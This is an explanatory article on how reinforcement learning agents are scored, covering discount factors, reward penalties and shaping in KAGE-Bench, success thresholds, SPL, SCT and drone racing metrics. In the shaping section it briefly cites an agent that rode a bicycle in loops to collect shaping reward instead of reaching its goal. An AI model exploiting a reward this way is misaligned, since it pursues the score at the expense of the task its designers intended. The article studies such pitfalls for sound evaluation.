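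In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and evaluation. He writes the training factors as a set, {γ_train}, because some methods train with several at once, and the evaluation factor as γ_eval. Researchers may choose different training factors for different algorithms, but he says they must use the same γ_eval for every algorithm they compare. His main example is a collection of about 60 Atari games, where researchers usually evaluate with, in effect, γ_eval = 1. Castro thinks the mismatch between training and evaluation factors may even be desirable, as a kind of test, but he says it deserves more thought than it gets.

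The choice of γ_eval can reverse a ranking of methods. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) introduces TimedTSP, a task in which a simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones. Each zone has its own deadline, and missing one ends the episode. The robot earns 1 for each new zone, plus a bonus for leftover time if it visits them all. Li and colleagues averaged each method's return over 500 episodes and scored the same behaviour with both discount factors.

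| Method | γ in training | Return with γ_eval = 0.99 | Return with γ_eval = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO, modified for undiscounted training | 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Separate networks for choosing zones and steering | 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

PPO trained with discounting ranks first on discounted return and last on undiscounted return. On one difficult map, two zones were close to their deadlines at the start. The discounted agents always went to the nearest zone first, and in most attempts they neglected the two urgent zones and soon failed. Agents trained with the modified, undiscounted version of PPO went straight to the urgent zones in every attempt. At γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies a reward a thousand steps away by about 0.00004, so losing that reward barely lowers the return the agent is trained to maximize.

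The method with separate networks also benefits from a hand-designed division of the task, so its lead is not all due to the discount factor. The reversal also does not occur in every task. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, which involves matching the colours of zones, this method beat discounted PPO on both measures.

### When the best discounted policy never finishes

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a three-state example in which the policy with the best discounted return has the worst total return. In s₁, the agent can stay or move to s₂, and either choice gives a reward of −1. In s₂, it can move to the terminal state, s₃, for a reward of −1, or return to s₁ for a reward of γ.

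There are four policies that always make the same choice in the same state. The table gives their returns from s₁ with γ = 0.99.

| Choice in s₁ | Choice in s₂ | Discounted return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Go back | −100 | −∞ |
| Stay | Finish | −100 | −∞ |
| Move to s₂ | Go back | −1 | −∞ |
| Move to s₂ | Finish | −1.99 | −2 |

An agent that goes back and forth between s₁ and s₂ earns −1, 0.99, −1, 0.99 and so on. It loses 0.01 on every round trip, so its total return falls without limit. Its discounted return is

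−1 + γ·γ − γ² + γ³·γ − γ⁴ + … = −1

because each reward for going back exactly cancels the next cost of leaving s₁. Finishing costs 2 in total, or 1.99 after discounting, so the discounted return favours the agent that never finishes. If an agent finished in training and went back and forth in evaluation, its discounted return gap would be −0.99, which would look like an improvement.

Yin and colleagues stress that bringing γ closer to 1 does not help. This holds in their example only because the reward for going back is γ itself, so changing γ also changes the task. If that reward stayed at 0.99, finishing would become the best policy once γ exceeded about 0.997. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) cites the general result, known as Blackwell optimality, that for any one task with finitely many states and actions, all discount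 factors between some threshold and 1 have the same optimal policies. The example therefore proves that no single γ below 1 is safe for every task, but it doesn't prove that there is a task in which every γ fails. Even so, a researcher will rarely know where the threshold lies.

One remedy from Yin and colleagues is to give the terminal state its own value, which acts as a bonus for finishing. In their example, any bonus above 1/γ, or about 1.01, makes finishing the best policy under discounting too.

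### The case for discounting

The main argument for discounting is that it makes training more stable. Rewards far in the future depend on many uncertain events, so their undiscounted sum varies widely between episodes and is hard for a network to learn to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots with five values of γ between 0.95 and 1. The best value was always below 1, even though they scored every agent on undiscounted return. Further experiments suggested that discounting helped partly by lowering variance and partly by helping the network learn useful internal features.

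Other researchers have found the same trade-off. Tang and colleagues report that simply raising γ to 0.999 in their robot tasks rarely works well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains agents to adjust the settings of another algorithm as it runs, finds that larger discount factors help with long-term planning but make learning less stable. Li and colleagues got better undiscounted returns from ordinary PPO by training it with discounting. Their modified version, which predicts both the average return and how much returns vary, did as well or better without discounting, but generally needed more experience. The instability may therefore be partly a weakness of current algorithms.

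Discounting stabilises learning, which is a good reason to use it during training. That reason doesn't apply when scoring the finished agent, because evaluation involves no learning.

Discounting can still make sense in evaluation, because delay sometimes matters. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with an undiscounted reward for reaching a goal has no incentive to get there quickly. The agent that slowed from 10 steps to 60 did get worse in speed, and if it were steering an ambulance, the discounted gap of 0.357 might describe the change more fairly than the undiscounted gap of zero.

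A discount factor used for evaluation should reflect how much delay reduces the value of success. With γ = 0.99, success at step 400 is worth less than 2% of immediate success, which few people would accept for a task that normally takes 400 steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses discounting to make language models write shorter chains of reasoning, since every extra token adds time and expense. But it chooses γ using an undiscounted measure, taking the lowest value that maintains accuracy on the training problems.

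Researchers can also penalize delay in the reward and leave the return undiscounted. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) treats γ as a setting of the learning algorithm rather than part of the task, and notes that any discounted task can be rewritten as an undiscounted one whose rewards depend on time. A simpler way to evaluate speed is to report success rate and average completion time separately, so that faster completion cannot offset a lower success rate.

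Setting γ = 1 in evaluation raises the gap in return from 0.018 to 1 for the agent that stops finishing the task. This change does not help when the agent fails in both conditions, or when the reward for finishing is small compared with what the agent earns or loses along the way.

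## How shaped rewards and penalties blur completion

In KAGE-Bench's platform game, finishing a level earns no reward of its own. An agent can therefore finish the level in every training episode and in no evaluation episode and still have a return gap near zero, even without discounting.

### The reward in KAGE-Env

Cherepanov and colleagues call the game KAGE-Env. Its ground rises and falls in steps, so the character has to jump to get across. The agent has eight actions, one for each combination of the left, right and jump buttons, including pressing none of them. Every episode lasts 500 time steps, whatever the agent does.

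The reward at time step t is

r_t = 0.2·n_t − 10·j_t − 5·i_t − 0.1

Here n_t is the amount of new ground the character covers, j_t is 1 if the agent presses jump and 0 otherwise, and i_t is 1 if the character is idle and 0 otherwise. New ground means distance beyond the furthest point so far, so the agent gets no reward for covering the same stretch twice. The jump penalty applies at every step the agent presses the button, even if the character does not leave the ground, so holding jump for ten steps adds up to a penalty of 100.

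Over a whole episode, the pieces of new ground add up to the furthest distance the character reaches, M. If the agent presses jump on J steps and the character is idle on I steps, the undiscounted return is

Return = 0.2·M − 10·J − 5·I − 50

A time penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 50 over 500 steps. Every episode has the same length, so the total penalty is the same for good and bad episodes.

Success depends only on whether the character reaches 490 units. Each unit of distance earns a reward of 0.2, including the one from 489 to 490. Those 490 units earn 98, so the penalty for pressing the jump button ten times is larger than the reward for covering the whole level.

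### A near miss that outscores a completed level

The table shows the return for three invented episodes. In each, the character moves one unit to the right on every step unless it is idle.

| Episode | Distance | Jump steps | Idle steps | Reward for new ground | Jump penalty | Idle penalty | Time cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed level | 498 | 12 | 2 | 99.6 | −120 | −10 | −50 | −80.4 |
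| Near miss | 485 | 5 | 15 | 97 | −50 | −75 | −50 | −78 |
| Stuck halfway | 245 | 5 | 255 | 49 | −50 | −1,275 | −50 | −1,326 |

The near miss scores 2.4 points more than the completed level because making seven fewer jumps reduces its penalties by more than the thirteen extra idle steps increase them. If every training episode went like the completed level and every evaluation episode like the near miss, the success rate would fall from 100% to 0%, but the return gap would be −2.4, which looks like a slight improvement.

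When the character moves one unit on every step that is not idle, M is 500 − I, and the formula simplifies to

Return = 50 − 10·J − 5.2·I

The agent succeeds if the character is idle for at most ten steps. An eleventh idle step turns success into failure but lowers the return by only 5.2, about half the penalty for pressing jump once. A return of −80 could come from a run of 500 units with 13 jump steps or from a run of 475 units with none, so we can estimate the distance from the return but can't tell whether the agent finished.

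The agent that gets stuck halfway is easy to spot from its return. Its idle penalties alone come to −1,275, and an agent that went from completing levels to getting stuck like this would have a return gap of about 1,246. In Cherepanov and colleagues' own game, return usually distinguishes a near miss from a catastrophic failure, although they warn that it may not. It mainly hides the difference between a near miss and a success.

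The game's configuration file describes the idle penalty as applying when the character's horizontal position does not change, so an agent could avoid it by pacing left and right near the start. If the agent also never pressed jump, it would finish with a return of about −50, which is better than the return for the completed level in the table. The trained agents do not seem to have done this often, since their average returns were below −1,400 in every evaluation where they covered less than half the required distance on average.

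A bonus for finishing would help, but it would have to be very large for return to reliably indicate success. A ten-point bonus would put the completed level above the near miss. For every successful episode to outscore every failed one, the bonus would have to be about 5,000 points, because an agent can finish a level while holding the jump button the whole way.

### Holding right and jump

Cherepanov and colleagues tested a policy that presses right and jump together on every step, and compared it with an agent that picks its actions at random.

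| Policy | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | −3,892.2 |
| Always right and jump | 0.59 | −5,000.3 |

Holding right and jump completes more than half the levels, but its return is 1,108 points lower than that of acting at random, which completes none. An agent that did the first in training and the second in evaluation would have a return gap of −1,108, which would look like a large improvement even though the agent had stopped completing levels.

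Both returns are close to what the formula gives. Half of the eight actions include jump, so a random agent presses it on about 250 steps and loses 2,500 points. Half of the actions press either both left and right or neither. If pressing both keeps the character still, the agent is idle on about 250 steps and loses another 1,250 points. With the time penalty, the total is about −3,800. About 20 more idle steps would explain the remaining difference, perhaps from walking into rises in the ground.

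For the policy that always presses right and jump, the jump penalty is exactly 5,000. The other terms must then add up to −0.3, which implies an average of about 9.7 idle steps and a distance of about 490 units. That distance is almost exactly the threshold for success, which is consistent with the policy's 59% success rate. The published returns must also be undiscounted, because with γ = 0.999 the jump penalties would total only about 3,936.

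Cherepanov and colleagues use this comparison to argue for reporting return as well as success. The policy holds down two buttons and never looks at the screen, so its success rate would stay at 59% however the background or lighting changed. Judged only by completions, it might seem a moderately good agent that generalises perfectly. Its return shows how different it is from an agent that has learnt to play. In one of the benchmark's training conditions, the trained agents had a similar success rate, 60%, and an average return of about −442.

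This is a good argument for recording penalties, which a success rate ignores. If a delivery robot reaches its destination but wears out its motors, its owner will want to know. It is a weaker argument for combining penalties and distance in a single number, because a policy can then make up for not finishing by jumping less. Reporting the success rate alongside the average numbers of jump steps and idle steps would also expose the policy that always jumps, without letting fewer jumps offset a failure to finish.

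### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers can add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best, provided the added rewards have a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. This might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

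F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and loses by moving back. This removes a common flaw in shaped rewards, where an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. In a well-known early example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, because each loop earned more shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several such problems to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. They also proved that potential-based shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the task.

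Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what the extra rewards add to the discounted return over an episode of N steps:

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))) = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The sum *telescopes*, meaning its middle terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s_1) when it arrives in s_1 and loses the same amount when it leaves, and the same happens at every other intermediate state. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain.

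The starting potential Φ(s_0) doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, and it leaves the return gap unchanged as long as episodes start from the same states in training and evaluation.

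In KAGE-Env, the reward for new ground has the potential-based form if γ = 1 and the potential is 0.2 times the furthest distance so far. The penalties don't have this form. An agent that loses 10 points for jumping never gets them back, so the penalties accumulate instead of cancelling. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, similarly notes that its rewards can include penalties for lack of progress, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It adds that a bonus given on every step can encourage an agent to delay the end of an episode.

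### What a time limit leaves behind

The cancellation is incomplete when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps. The term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains in the return and depends on the agent's final state, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that episodes are normally cut off in practice, because learning algorithms cannot run them forever.

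Grześ gives an example in which an agent can move from a state with a potential of 0 to either of two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes every discount factor in common use.

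Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, so that the final step takes back all the potential the agent has built up. An earlier suggestion was to make the last shaping reward zero, but that only moves the problem back one step, to the potential of the previous state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the zero-potential rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short.

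This remedy restores the original return, even when that return gives no information about progress. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, with the remedy, every episode that misses the goal has the same return if the only reward is for reaching it. Suppose the platform game gave a reward of 1 for success, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to the distance divided by 490. Without the remedy, a run of 480 units would return 0.98 and a run of 10 units would return 0.02, but with it both would return 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* deliberately keeps non-zero potentials in its final states, even though this may change the best policy.

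Shaping rewards also telescope only if they use the same discount factor as the return. If researchers train with γ below 1 but leave the shaping rewards in when they report undiscounted returns, the terms no longer cancel. For example, the potential might be 0.2 times the distance from the start, with γ = 0.999 and a final potential of zero. If a character runs the whole level at one unit per step for 500 steps, its shaping rewards sum to zero with discounting but to about −25 without it. A character that never moves gets zero either way, so in the undiscounted return, shaping favors it by about 25 points over the character that ran the whole level.

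The simplest solution is to leave the shaping rewards out when scoring the agent. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes it as standard to train the agent on the shaped reward and evaluate it on the original one. KAGE-Env has no original reward, because its return consists entirely of the reward for new ground and the penalties. Apart from that return, only the 490-unit threshold defines the task.

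### An ant that never reaches its goal

A reward based on distance can also hide complete failure to finish. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, include a set of maze tasks in a collection of recorded demonstrations for training agents from images. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", starts at a random place in a maze and has to reach a green sphere at another random place. The reward at each step is

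r = −d / d_max

Here d is the length of the shortest path from the ant to the sphere, and d_max is the longest such path from any point in the maze. The reward is therefore between −1 and 0. Touching the sphere ends the episode, so the ant's only benefit from finishing is that it stops losing points.

An ant that gets close to the sphere loses very little on each step, even if it never touches the sphere. For example, an ant that starts at half the maximum distance and walks steadily to the sphere in 100 steps has a return of about −25. An ant that stays at 5% of the maximum distance for 500 steps also has a return of −25. KAGE-Env has no equivalent, because a character that stops just short of the threshold loses 5 points for every step it stands still.

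Ortiz and colleagues found a large discrepancy between reward and task completion. One of their agents first learnt to compress images into a short code from which it could predict the next code, and then learnt to copy the demonstrated actions. In the maze tasks it never reached the sphere, "despite often attaining reasonable scores in the reward". They found the discrepancy because they had also measured the share of 30 evaluation episodes in which each agent reached the goal, and the average speed towards the goal in those episodes.

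They added these measures because the return also depends on how far from the sphere the ant starts. Returns in the recorded demonstrations can vary a lot for reasons like this. In the empty maze, episodes from an expert policy had returns from −160.9 to −0.9, with an average of −26.6. In the mazes with one obstacle, a quarter of the episodes from a half-trained policy scored above −20.2, while half of the expert's scored below −46.1. If the ant tended to start closer to the sphere in evaluation than in training, its return would rise even if it were no better at finding the way.

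The agent that learnt directly from images to copy the demonstrated actions had both the highest return and the highest success rate. Comparing returns therefore identified the best method in this case, but gave a misleading impression of one of the others.

Return is also a more natural measure for the collection's other tasks, in which simulated bodies have to walk or run. Ortiz and colleagues describe the reward for these tasks as 1 on each step when the body moves faster than a target speed and 0 otherwise. The tasks have no point at which they are complete, and the return counts the steps on which the agent does what its designers want.

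## How distance, progress and success are defined

An agent's return depends on the penalties its designer set for each jump and each idle step. Distance, progress and success depend only on where the agent ends up, so discounting and penalties can't distort them. Their weaknesses come mostly from averaging and from the exact wording of the success condition.

### One position, three measures

In KAGE-Bench's platform game, let x_init be the character's horizontal position at the start of an episode and x_T its position at the end. D is the distance that success requires, 490 units. For each episode, Cherepanov and colleagues define:

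Distance = x_T − x_init

Progress = (x_T − x_init) / D

Success = 1 if x_T − x_init ≥ D, and 0 otherwise

Progress is distance divided by D, so readers can interpret it without knowing how long the level is and compare it across levels of different lengths. In KAGE-Bench, D is the same for every level, so progress adds no information to distance, and the published percentage gaps for the two differ only by rounding. Progress can be above 1 or below 0, since a run of 498 units gives 1.02 and a character that ends up behind its starting point has negative progress. Success records only which side of the line the character is on.

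None of these measures depends on how the character got to its final position. A run with two jumps and a run with two hundred score the same if they end in the same place. The return in this game includes reward for the furthest point reached, while distance uses the final position. A character that runs 300 units and walks back 50 earns the reward for 300 but has a distance of 250.

### What an average leaves out

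Average progress is as ambiguous as average return. A value of 0.5 could come from an agent that completes the task in half its episodes and never leaves the start in the others, or from one that stops halfway every time.

Average progress generally sets only an upper limit on the success rate. Every successful episode has progress of at least 1, so if no episode has negative progress, the success rate cannot exceed the average progress. An average of 0.98 is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 98%. Only an average above 1 guarantees at least one success.

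Reporting the success rate as well helps, but it does not show how progress varied among the failed episodes. Suppose the success rate is 50% and average progress is 0.75. The failed episodes then average 0.5. Again, they may all have stopped halfway, or half may have nearly succeeded while the other half made almost no progress. Telling these cases apart requires the distribution of distances across episodes.

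An average success rate can also hide a failed training run. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) compares two ways of training a robot to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it, with 15 training runs of each. A single policy for the whole task averaged 91.4% success, and a chain of three separately trained skills averaged 85.8%. But one of the single-policy runs never succeeded, so the other fourteen must have averaged about 98%. The chain's worst run succeeded 66.7% of the time. Someone who can train only once might therefore prefer the chain, though the single policy is the better choice if there is time to train several and keep the best.

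KAGE-Bench's averages probably include similar cases. In one training condition with a black background, the average success rate over ten runs is 0.90 (standard error 0.10) and the average distance is 455.5 (standard error 43.3). Nine runs that always succeed and one that never does would give exactly those success figures, though no single agent would succeed 90% of the time. The distance figures would fit the same split, with nine runs averaging about 499 units and one averaging about 66.

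### From images to a policy on states

If progress falls after the background changes, a researcher will want to know whether the background caused the fall. The equivalence that Cherepanov and colleagues prove between playing from images and running the averaged policy π_ξ answers this. The proof has four steps:

1. Write out one time step. The game draws an image o_t from O_ξ(· | s_t), the network draws an action a_t from π(· | o_t), and the game draws the next state from P(· | s_t, a_t), its rule for how states follow one another.
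2. Fix the state and average over the images. The probability of an action is its probability given each image, weighted by how often the game draws that image. The network sees only the image, so knowing the state as well would not change its choice. The average is therefore π_ξ(a | s_t).
3. Replace the image and the network with a single draw from π_ξ(· | s_t). The action has the same probabilities as before. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so its probabilities are also the same.
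4. Repeat from the beginning. Both versions start from the same distribution of states and follow the same rule at every step, so whole episodes have the same distribution.

Any number F that one can calculate from the states and actions of an episode must then have the same distribution in both versions. For training settings ξ and evaluation settings ξ′, this gives

E[F | π, ξ] − E[F | π, ξ′] = E[F | π_ξ] − E[F | π_ξ′]

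What holds for the return gap therefore also holds for gaps in distance, progress and success.

A level with only two states illustrates this. The character must jump at each of two successive rises in the ground, and a missed jump ends the episode. Progress is the share of rises cleared. When the background is black, the network jumps with probability 0.9 at the first rise and 0.8 at the second. When it is purple, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Training uses only the black background. In evaluation, the game picks black or purple with equal chance each time it draws an image, so the average probabilities of jumping are 0.55 at the first rise and 0.60 at the second.

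| Condition | Jumps at first rise | Jumps at second rise | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Evaluation | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The gap is 0.39 in success and 0.37 in progress. Both gaps depend only on the jump probabilities, not on the game's colours.

The result assumes that the dynamics and rewards stay the same. KAGE-Env also lets users change gravity and friction, but the benchmark keeps these fixed within each pair of conditions. The result also assumes that the agent has no memory, because an agent that remembered a purple image at the first rise might act differently at the second. The benchmark's standard agents meet this condition, since they see one frame at a time.

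The game must also draw each image afresh from the current state. If it instead chose a colour once per episode, half the evaluation episodes would succeed with probability 0.72 and half with probability 0.08. The success rate would then be 0.40, not the 0.33 predicted from the averaged policy. KAGE-Env chooses backgrounds once per episode, but applying the theorem to each background separately and averaging the results solves this. The positions of moving distractors must count as part of the state, because they carry over from one image to the next.

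When these conditions are met, a researcher can attribute a gap to the visual change, because nothing else differs. The theorem does not help with choosing a measure, because it holds equally well for the number of jumps, or for whether the character's final position is an even number. Cherepanov and colleagues call the theorem "purely representational", since it only redescribes what the agent does.

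### Where the line lies

Suppose an agent always runs 495 units in training and 485 in evaluation. With a threshold of 490, its success rate falls from 100% to 0%. In both conditions, it would always succeed at a threshold of 480 and always fail at 497. Cherepanov and colleagues chose 490 because it requires nearly all of a perfect run, and they say they did not tune it to exaggerate the gaps.

Thresholds vary much more in robot navigation, where a robot, usually simulated, has to find its way to a goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues recommend a default threshold of twice the robot's width in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), which is 0.4 metres for a robot 0.2 metres wide. For robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical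 threshold, so a robot that stops a metre from its goal would succeed under this threshold but fail under the 0.4-metre one.

A fixed threshold also makes results noisy when an agent tends to stop near it. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that takes nearly the same path every time but, because its motors are imprecise, stops sometimes just inside the threshold and sometimes just outside. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a success rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of five percentage points.

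Anderson and colleagues suggest extra measures, including repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds. In the platform game, this means plotting the share of episodes that reach each distance. The plot shows the full distribution of distances, so it also solves the problem with averages.

### Success at any moment or at the end

Some benchmarks count an episode as successful if the agent meets the success condition at any moment. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, checks the condition at every simulation step and still counts a success if the robot later undoes it. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks for robot arms, checks it at the end of the episode, at a time fixed in advance.

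The difference can be large. *SPECOLA* (2026) replayed 47 episodes that a benchmark had counted as successes on a task with two mugs, and let the robot policy continue for another second in each. The goal held throughout that second in only 16. In one of the other 31, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of the 31 may be real successes that the policy then undid, since the benchmark had never required it to stop, but an owner who found the mug back in the air would still not consider the task done.

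For navigation, Anderson and colleagues want the robot to signal that it has finished, and they judge success by its position at that moment. Otherwise a robot could pass the goal without recognising it and still be counted as successful. Researchers sometimes also report the *oracle success rate*, which counts every episode in which the robot came within the threshold distance of the goal at any step. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* explains that an oracle rate far above the ordinary success rate suggests that the robot has trouble deciding when to stop.

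Cherepanov and colleagues define success by final position, but label some of their plots "success-once". The discrepancy hardly matters in their game, because a character that reaches the threshold has at most ten steps left to turn back.

The definition of success should also include time limits and retries. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) distinguishes between states from which an agent would eventually reach its goal and states from which it would do so in time. With a short limit, some agents that are only slow count as failures. For example, a KAGE-Env character that loses eleven steps fails, but would succeed if it had a few more. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. With three independent attempts per task, a robot needs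 only about a 54% success rate on each attempt to reach 90% overall.

### Distance to a goal behind a wall

Only one direction matters in the platform game, so distance from the start is a fair measure of progress. A robot in a building can travel a long way from its starting point and end up no nearer to the goal, so researchers instead measure how much of the distance to the goal it has covered. They must also decide how to measure that distance.

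Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring *geodesic distance*, the length of the shortest path the robot could take. Suppose the goal is 8 metres away in a straight line and 10 metres away by the shortest path. The robot ends up on the wrong side of a wall, 1 metre from the goal in a straight line but 12 metres away by the only route. Its progress is 88% by straight-line distance but −20% by geodesic distance, because it now has further to travel than when it started. A straight-line threshold of 3 metres would count this as a success. Computing geodesic distance requires a map of the building, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder to get in a real house.

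### Absolute and relative gaps

For distance, progress and success, Cherepanov and colleagues report the gap as a percentage of the training value. For success it is

ΔSR = 100% × (SR_train − SR_eval) / SR_train

The relative gap is the share of its training success that an agent loses, so a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative gaps of 50%. This makes the measure useful for comparing agents that are all competent in training. It becomes unstable when training success is low, as return ratios do when their denominator is near zero.

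Each KAGE-Bench evaluation uses 128 episodes. If an agent succeeds in one of 128 training episodes, its relative gap is 100% with no successes in evaluation, 0% with one, and −100% with two. The absolute gap is less than one percentage point in each case. Cherepanov and colleagues sensibly left out of their table several training methods that reached only about 1% success in training.

Relative gaps also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 95%, the relative loss is about 4%, but the agent fails five times as often. If each failure destroys a robot, the fivefold rise in failures matters more.

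For return, KAGE-Bench reports the absolute difference, |J_train − J_eval|. This avoids dividing by a negative return but makes an improvement look like a loss. In one pair of conditions, the average return rose from −277.7 in training to −255.0 in evaluation, and the table lists a gap of 22.7, the same as if the return had fallen by that amount.

### Success weighted by path length

A robot that reaches the kitchen after touring every bedroom has succeeded, but not very well. Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that gives it partial credit, *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

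SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of episodes. S_i is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that stops at the near edge of the success zone can travel slightly less than ℓ_i, so the maximum is needed to keep the score from exceeding 1.

For example, a robot might run four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It reaches the goal in three of them, after travelling 10, 20 and 40 metres, and fails in the other. Its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or about 0.44, and its success rate is 75%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives 0.58, the average efficiency of the successful episodes.

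SPL alone does not separate reliability from efficiency. As Anderson and colleagues note, a robot that succeeds half the time by the best route scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. The second robot would be much better for a task such as delivering medicine.

Two training methods can score nearly the same on SPL but differ widely in success rate. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained navigation agents in four simulated buildings, some with PPO and some by copying recorded shortest paths. After Song doubled the number of recordings, the copying agents nearly matched PPO on SPL for new routes and new buildings, but still had a much lower success rate. The copying agents' SPL equalled their success rate, which means they took the shortest path whenever they arrived. The PPO agents arrived more often but by longer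 routes.

Like the success rate, SPL scores every failure the same. Batra and colleagues add that SPL isn't comparable across datasets with very different path lengths, because a detour of a given size lowers it less on a long route than on a short one.

Turning on the spot costs nothing at all in SPL, because it adds no distance. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, therefore replace length with time:

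SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which a robot that moves the same way could reach the goal. In tests on a real robot, an agent that could steer while moving was 35% faster than one that had to stop for each turn, though both had the same top speeds. The agent that stops tends to get a higher SPL because it stays closer to the shortest path.

The paper on success weighted by completion time (SCT) considered averaging the completion times of successful episodes, but that average has no obvious best value and rises in larger buildings. It can also improve when an agent gets worse, because an agent that starts failing on all the long routes has only short ones left in its average. SCT avoids this by scoring each failure as 0, but calculating T, the shortest possible completion time, for each episode requires a map and a model of how the robot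 moves.

### Scoring drones on unseen tracks

Calculating the fastest possible path is impractical for a racing drone on dozens of tracks. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, use a measure that doesn't need it. They also reject return, because its scale differs between tracks, and plain success, because it ignores speed. Their *performance-weighted success score* is

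S_pw = (1/|T_test|) Σ success(τ) × score(τ)

The sum runs over the tracks τ in the test set T_test. Success is 1 if the drone completes at least one lap without crashing. The score is 1 divided by the drone's fastest lap time in seconds.

The evaluation used 40 tracks that the drones had not trained on, nine designed by people and 31 by software, with 25 simulated flights on each. The paper's agent scored 0.1652 and an earlier method scored 0.0222, a ratio of 7.4. Their reported success rates were 69.8% and 2.4%, a ratio of 29.

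The earlier method's success rate of 2.4% and score of 0.0222 are hard to reconcile. If the score were averaged over all flights, these figures would imply laps of about one second, but the method took between 4.7 and 7.5 seconds on the well-known tracks it completed. Green and colleagues say that they average scores over successful trials, so a track may get full credit even if most flights on it crash. The two figures may also come from different settings, since Green and colleagues limited the earlier method's thrust in at least one comparison. Either way, the success rate shows much more clearly how often the drones crash.

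The score can also favor reckless flying. An agent that completes 70% of tracks with four-second laps scores 0.175, while one that completes every track with six-second laps scores 0.167. Yet Green and colleagues mention that a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone. Scores are comparable only on the same test set, as they acknowledge, because longer tracks lower every agent's score.

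Their own analysis shows why it helps to keep the parts separate. When they gave the agent a memory, its score fell by 13.4%. They needed its success rate and lap times to tell that it was crashing more often, not flying more slowly.

### Reading success, progress and return together

*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports a partial-progress score alongside final success. It interprets a high progress score with low success as a sign that the robot completes parts of a task but often misses a requirement. Return adds information because it includes penalties that the other two measures leave out.

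The table applies this to a task like the platform game. A return is high or low relative to the returns of a random agent and a competent agent under the same conditions. The table omits high success with low average progress because that combination is impossible in such a task.

| Success rate | Average progress | Return | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The agent completes the task efficiently | Whether this holds in evaluation as well as training |
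| High | High | Low | It finishes but incurs heavy penalties, like the policy that always holds right and jump | Jump steps and idle steps per episode |
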